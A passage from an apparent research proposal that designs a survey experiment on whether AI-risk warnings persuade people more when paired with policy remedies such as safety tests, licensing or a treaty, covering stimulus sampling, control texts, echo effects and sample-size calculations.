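Researchers would write eight warnings about catastrophe, eight about nearer harms and six wordings of each remedy. A computer would then pair a random warning with a random remedy. The threat-only group and the paired groups would read the same eight warnings, so a badly written warning would affect every group equally.

With only one warning, a peculiarity of that text could decide the result. Suppose proposing safety tests in a warning raises support by 0.1 standard deviations on average, but the effect varies across warnings with a standard deviation of 0.1. An experiment with one warning could easily find no effect, or twice the average, however many people took part. With eight warnings, the error from this variation falls to 0.1 ÷ √8, or about 0.035. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, add that using too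 few texts can leave researchers unsure whether they have tested the idea they meant to test.

*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) suggests that five to ten texts are often enough if researchers choose them well and report the result for each. One of its examples is a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed. On average, readers found this more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

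Researchers could choose the texts with the systematic, reproducible sampling procedure that Simonsohn and two colleagues propose in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*. For AI, they could list the routes to catastrophe (an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack, loss of control) and write both a detailed and a general warning for each. Detail can help or hurt a message, as in the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, where a 14-month wait for a specialist was the second most common subject of both praise and criticism from participants. Supporters of each of the three views should write some of the texts, so that no side can blame the result on how its opponents wrote them.

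The texts describing each remedy should have the same tone. If the treaty text began with "Fortunately" and the licensing text did not, the experiment would partly compare tone as well as policy. Raters who don't know the study's purpose could score every text for optimism, and the researchers could rewrite any that stood out. The raters should score how optimistic the writing is, not how hopeful it makes them feel, because reading about a remedy may affect people by making them hopeful.

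The groups that get no warning also need a description of the policy that doesn't imply danger. "Congress could require tests for dangerous abilities" is itself a mild warning. A more neutral sentence is "Congress could require AI companies to pass independent tests before they release their most powerful models." The messages that pair a warning with the policy would use the same sentence, adding only "To reduce this danger" at the start.

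Some combinations of harm and remedy will sound odd. A treaty seems excessive as a response to chatbots that harm children, and safety tests don't obviously save jobs. Researchers should first run a pilot study in which people rate how well each remedy fits each harm. Otherwise warnings about catastrophe might do better only because the chosen remedies suit them.

### What the comparison groups read

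A message that pairs the threat with a remedy is longer than a threat-only message, so the threat-only group should read neutral filler in place of the remedy, such as a sentence about where companies build data centres. If the filler were more warning, the experiment would compare a remedy with extra fear, as Feinberg and Willer's did.

The As-If Machine experiments of October 2026, on science funding and satellite cybersecurity, show how much the choice of comparison group matters. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who wrote about the issue with people who used the AI system for unrelated writing and with people who read an expert-written story on the same issue. The table shows how much more the first group supported the policy than each of the others did, in standard deviations.

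| Subject | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The researchers would have reported that the system raised support for science funding if they had made only the first comparison, and no clear effect if they had made only the second. The figures also imply that people who read the science story, about a girl cured of cancer, were 0.06 standard deviations less supportive than people who had written about something unrelated. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it illustrates how a comparison text could have effects of its own.

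Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, recommend averaging over many filler texts when researchers don't know what effects a filler might have. They generated 5,000 with GPT-2, an early language model. An AI experiment could draw its filler from a similar pool. Comparing the people who read filler with a group that reads nothing would show whether the filler itself had changed opinions.

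### Whether readers noticed the remedy and believed in it

A remedy can't affect readers who skim past it, so the experiment should check who noticed it. After the main questions, everyone should answer an open question such as "What, if anything, did the text say should be done?" Asking this earlier would draw extra attention to the remedy. Battiston and colleagues asked their comprehension questions straight after the politician's statement, and they think the questions reinforced its message. The analysis should keep people who missed the remedy, because removing them only from the paired groups would make the groups no longer comparable.

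The same question would show how many threat-only readers come up with a remedy on their own. It may also help to detect AI agents that fill in surveys for money. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from January and February 2026 in which nine kinds of agent each completed a survey 40 times. Every kind failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers separated agents from humans best, though newer agents may be harder to spot. If a tenth of the participants were agents unaffected by any message, a true effect of 0.1 would look like 0.09, and the experiment would need about 23% more participants to detect it.

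All participants should also rate whether each of the four remedies would work and whether governments could carry it out. Ratings alone would have the same weakness as Roniger's mediation analysis, because people who already like a policy tend to think it works. So a random half of the people who read about a remedy should also read evidence for it, for example that governments already require safety tests for aircraft and medicines. The other half would read filler text. If Witte is right, the evidence should raise support, and the increase should be largest after a warning about catastrophe.

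### The echo problem

People who have just read about licensing may endorse it because the message named it, or because they have guessed what the researchers want to hear. Battiston and colleagues' petitions had this problem, since their text mirrored the politician's statements. Researchers who asked only about the remedy in the message could mistake these responses for persuasion.

To check whether participants are just echoing the remedy they read about, the experiment would ask every participant about all four remedies, AI policies that no message mentions (such as export controls), and regulation in general. Suppose, using invented figures, that a message about licensing raises support for licensing by 8 points and support for the unmentioned policies by 3. Echoing the word "licensing" can't explain the 3 points. It could explain the other 5, but so could a good case for licensing in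 particular.

The messages might also make people more likely to support any policy, whether or not it concerns AI. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) describes a test in Pakistan for a similar problem. People who had received training called 59% of news items fake, compared with 54% in the control group. The survey included two placebo items to check whether training made people call more things fake in general. Training did not raise the share who called these items fake, but about 90% of both groups did so, which left little room for an increase. An AI survey should therefore include a few policies unrelated to AI that about half the public supports.

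Support could also fall for a policy the message doesn't mention. If people who read about testing support a treaty less than people who read the warning alone, the information about testing may have reassured them. The hopeful article seems to have had this effect on answers to Roniger's question about a pause.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error: 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. If outcomes are in standard deviations and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2/n). Setting the difference d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

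n per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

An interaction compares four group averages, so its standard error is √(4/n). For an interaction of size i,

n per group = 4 × 2.8² ÷ i² ≈ 31.4 ÷ i²

The table applies both formulas, first to an effect of 0.1 and then to a study of Roniger's size, with 1,200 people in four groups.

| | Difference between two groups | Interaction in a two-by-two design |
|---|---|---|
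| People needed to detect 0.1 | 1,570 per group | 3,140 per group, about 12,500 in all |
| Smallest effect that 300 per group can detect | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Chance that 300 per group detect an effect of 0.1 | 23% | 14% |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is worth finding because it is about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that 78% of people support. A study with 300 people per group would usually miss it. If such a study did find a significant interaction, its estimate would be at least 0.23, more than double the true value.

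*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why detecting interactions takes so many people. In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If it is also half as large, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise, so detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A main effect of 0.2 needs 784 people in total, and an interaction of 0.1 needs 12,544. The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half as large as the main effect. If the two were equal, the interaction would need only four times as many people. Detecting the 2-point interaction in the invented example of support for AI regulation (60%, 65%, 66% and 69%) would take even more people, about 71,000.

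For the full design, the three groups that read no remedy should have 3,140 people each, because each serves as the comparison for four others. The other thirteen groups, including the one that reads nothing, need 1,570 each. That makes 29,830 people. The experiment could then detect:

- a difference of 0.09 between the threat-only message about catastrophe and any one paired message, or 0.10 after correction for testing four remedies
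- an interaction of 0.12 between the catastrophe warning and any one remedy, or 0.09 with the four remedies pooled.

Rilla and colleagues paid their human participants £9 an hour. At that rate, before the platform's fees, a ten-minute survey of this size would cost about £45,000. An advocate who only wants to know whether a warning about catastrophe should mention safety tests could compare two groups of 1,570 people for under £5,000.

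Asking about support both before and after the message would make the estimates more precise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this with 13,163 Americans. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, as this one would, the extra question typically cut the standard error by about 41% but shrank the measured effect by about 21%. On balance, this improves precision as much as having about 1.8 times as many participants.

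But a question about licensing before the message would introduce the threat-only group to a remedy, as happened in the Existential Risk Observatory's study. Lundgren and Tallberg began their survey by asking whether AI is "an opportunity or a risk to human society", which names no policy. That question is safer but probably predicts support for regulation less well, so it would add less precision. A separate survey two weeks earlier, with the AI policies hidden among many others, would be better. It would also show who already disliked each remedy, which a test of solution aversion requires. Some people would not return for the main survey, and *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the gain in precision assumes the sample stays the same size. The researchers should recruit extra people at the start and assign messages only to those who come back.

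Since support for regulation starts high, the answer scale also needs to leave room for increases. Ashkinaze and colleagues used two policy questions in their first experiment and found little change. In the second, they switched to seven sliders from 0 to 100, partly to reduce ceiling effects.

### A real action and a later survey

Participants should be able to take a real action, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus payment. The petition should ask for AI regulation in general, because naming licensing would bring back the echo problem. Each person should get a private link that records their choice and appears straight after the question, unlike the link in Battiston and colleagues' survey, which did neither.

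When few people act, even a large experiment can miss a difference. If 3% of the threat-only group signs, detecting a rise to 4% takes about 5,300 people per group. If 25% signs, as in Social Change Lab's British trial, detecting the same proportional rise, to 33%, takes about 460 per group. Making the action easy is therefore much cheaper than recruiting more people.

A month later, the researchers should repeat the questions about risk, fatalism and support. If 70% of participants returned, the experiment could detect a lasting effect of about 0.07 between the threat-only group and the four paired groups combined. If only 26% returned, the share that Battiston and colleagues questioned again, it could detect only 0.12, so it could miss an initial effect of 0.1 even if that effect persisted in full.

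### Which results would support which view

The researchers should decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter. With a threshold of 0.1, the full experiment could show that a remedy adds nothing useful. If the estimate for one remedy were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.06 to +0.06. With 300 people per group, the interval would run from −0.16 to +0.16, which would not rule out a useful or harmful effect.

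In the table, "unregulated risk" means the risk people expect if governments do nothing.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe warning alone increases fatalism. A remedy reduces fatalism and raises support, especially with evidence that it works. | Warnings need remedies |
| The catastrophe warning alone raises support without increasing fatalism. Testing adds less than 0.1 and lowers perceived unregulated risk, while a treaty does not lower it. | Warn bluntly |
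| Messages about nearer harms raise support and action more than messages about catastrophe, whether or not they name a remedy. | Start from nearer harms |
| A remedy raises support by the same amount with and without a warning, and fatalism doesn't change. | None of the three: the remedy persuades people by itself |
| A remedy lowers perceived unregulated risk, but only among people who already disliked that remedy. | Solution aversion: name a different remedy |
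| Support rises only for the policy in the message, and the rise disappears within a month. | None of the three: probably an echo |

The best remedy to propose could also depend on the advocate's goal. A message proposing testing might win the most support, while one proposing a treaty might make the danger most believable. In that case, an advocate trying to pass a bill this year would choose testing, and one trying to persuade the public that AI could cause a catastrophe would choose the treaty.

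Even if messages about nearer harms clearly did better, that wouldn't answer Soares's objection about the resulting laws. The survey should therefore end by asking respondents to choose between two bills, one that requires tests only for harm to children and one that also requires tests for catastrophic dangers.
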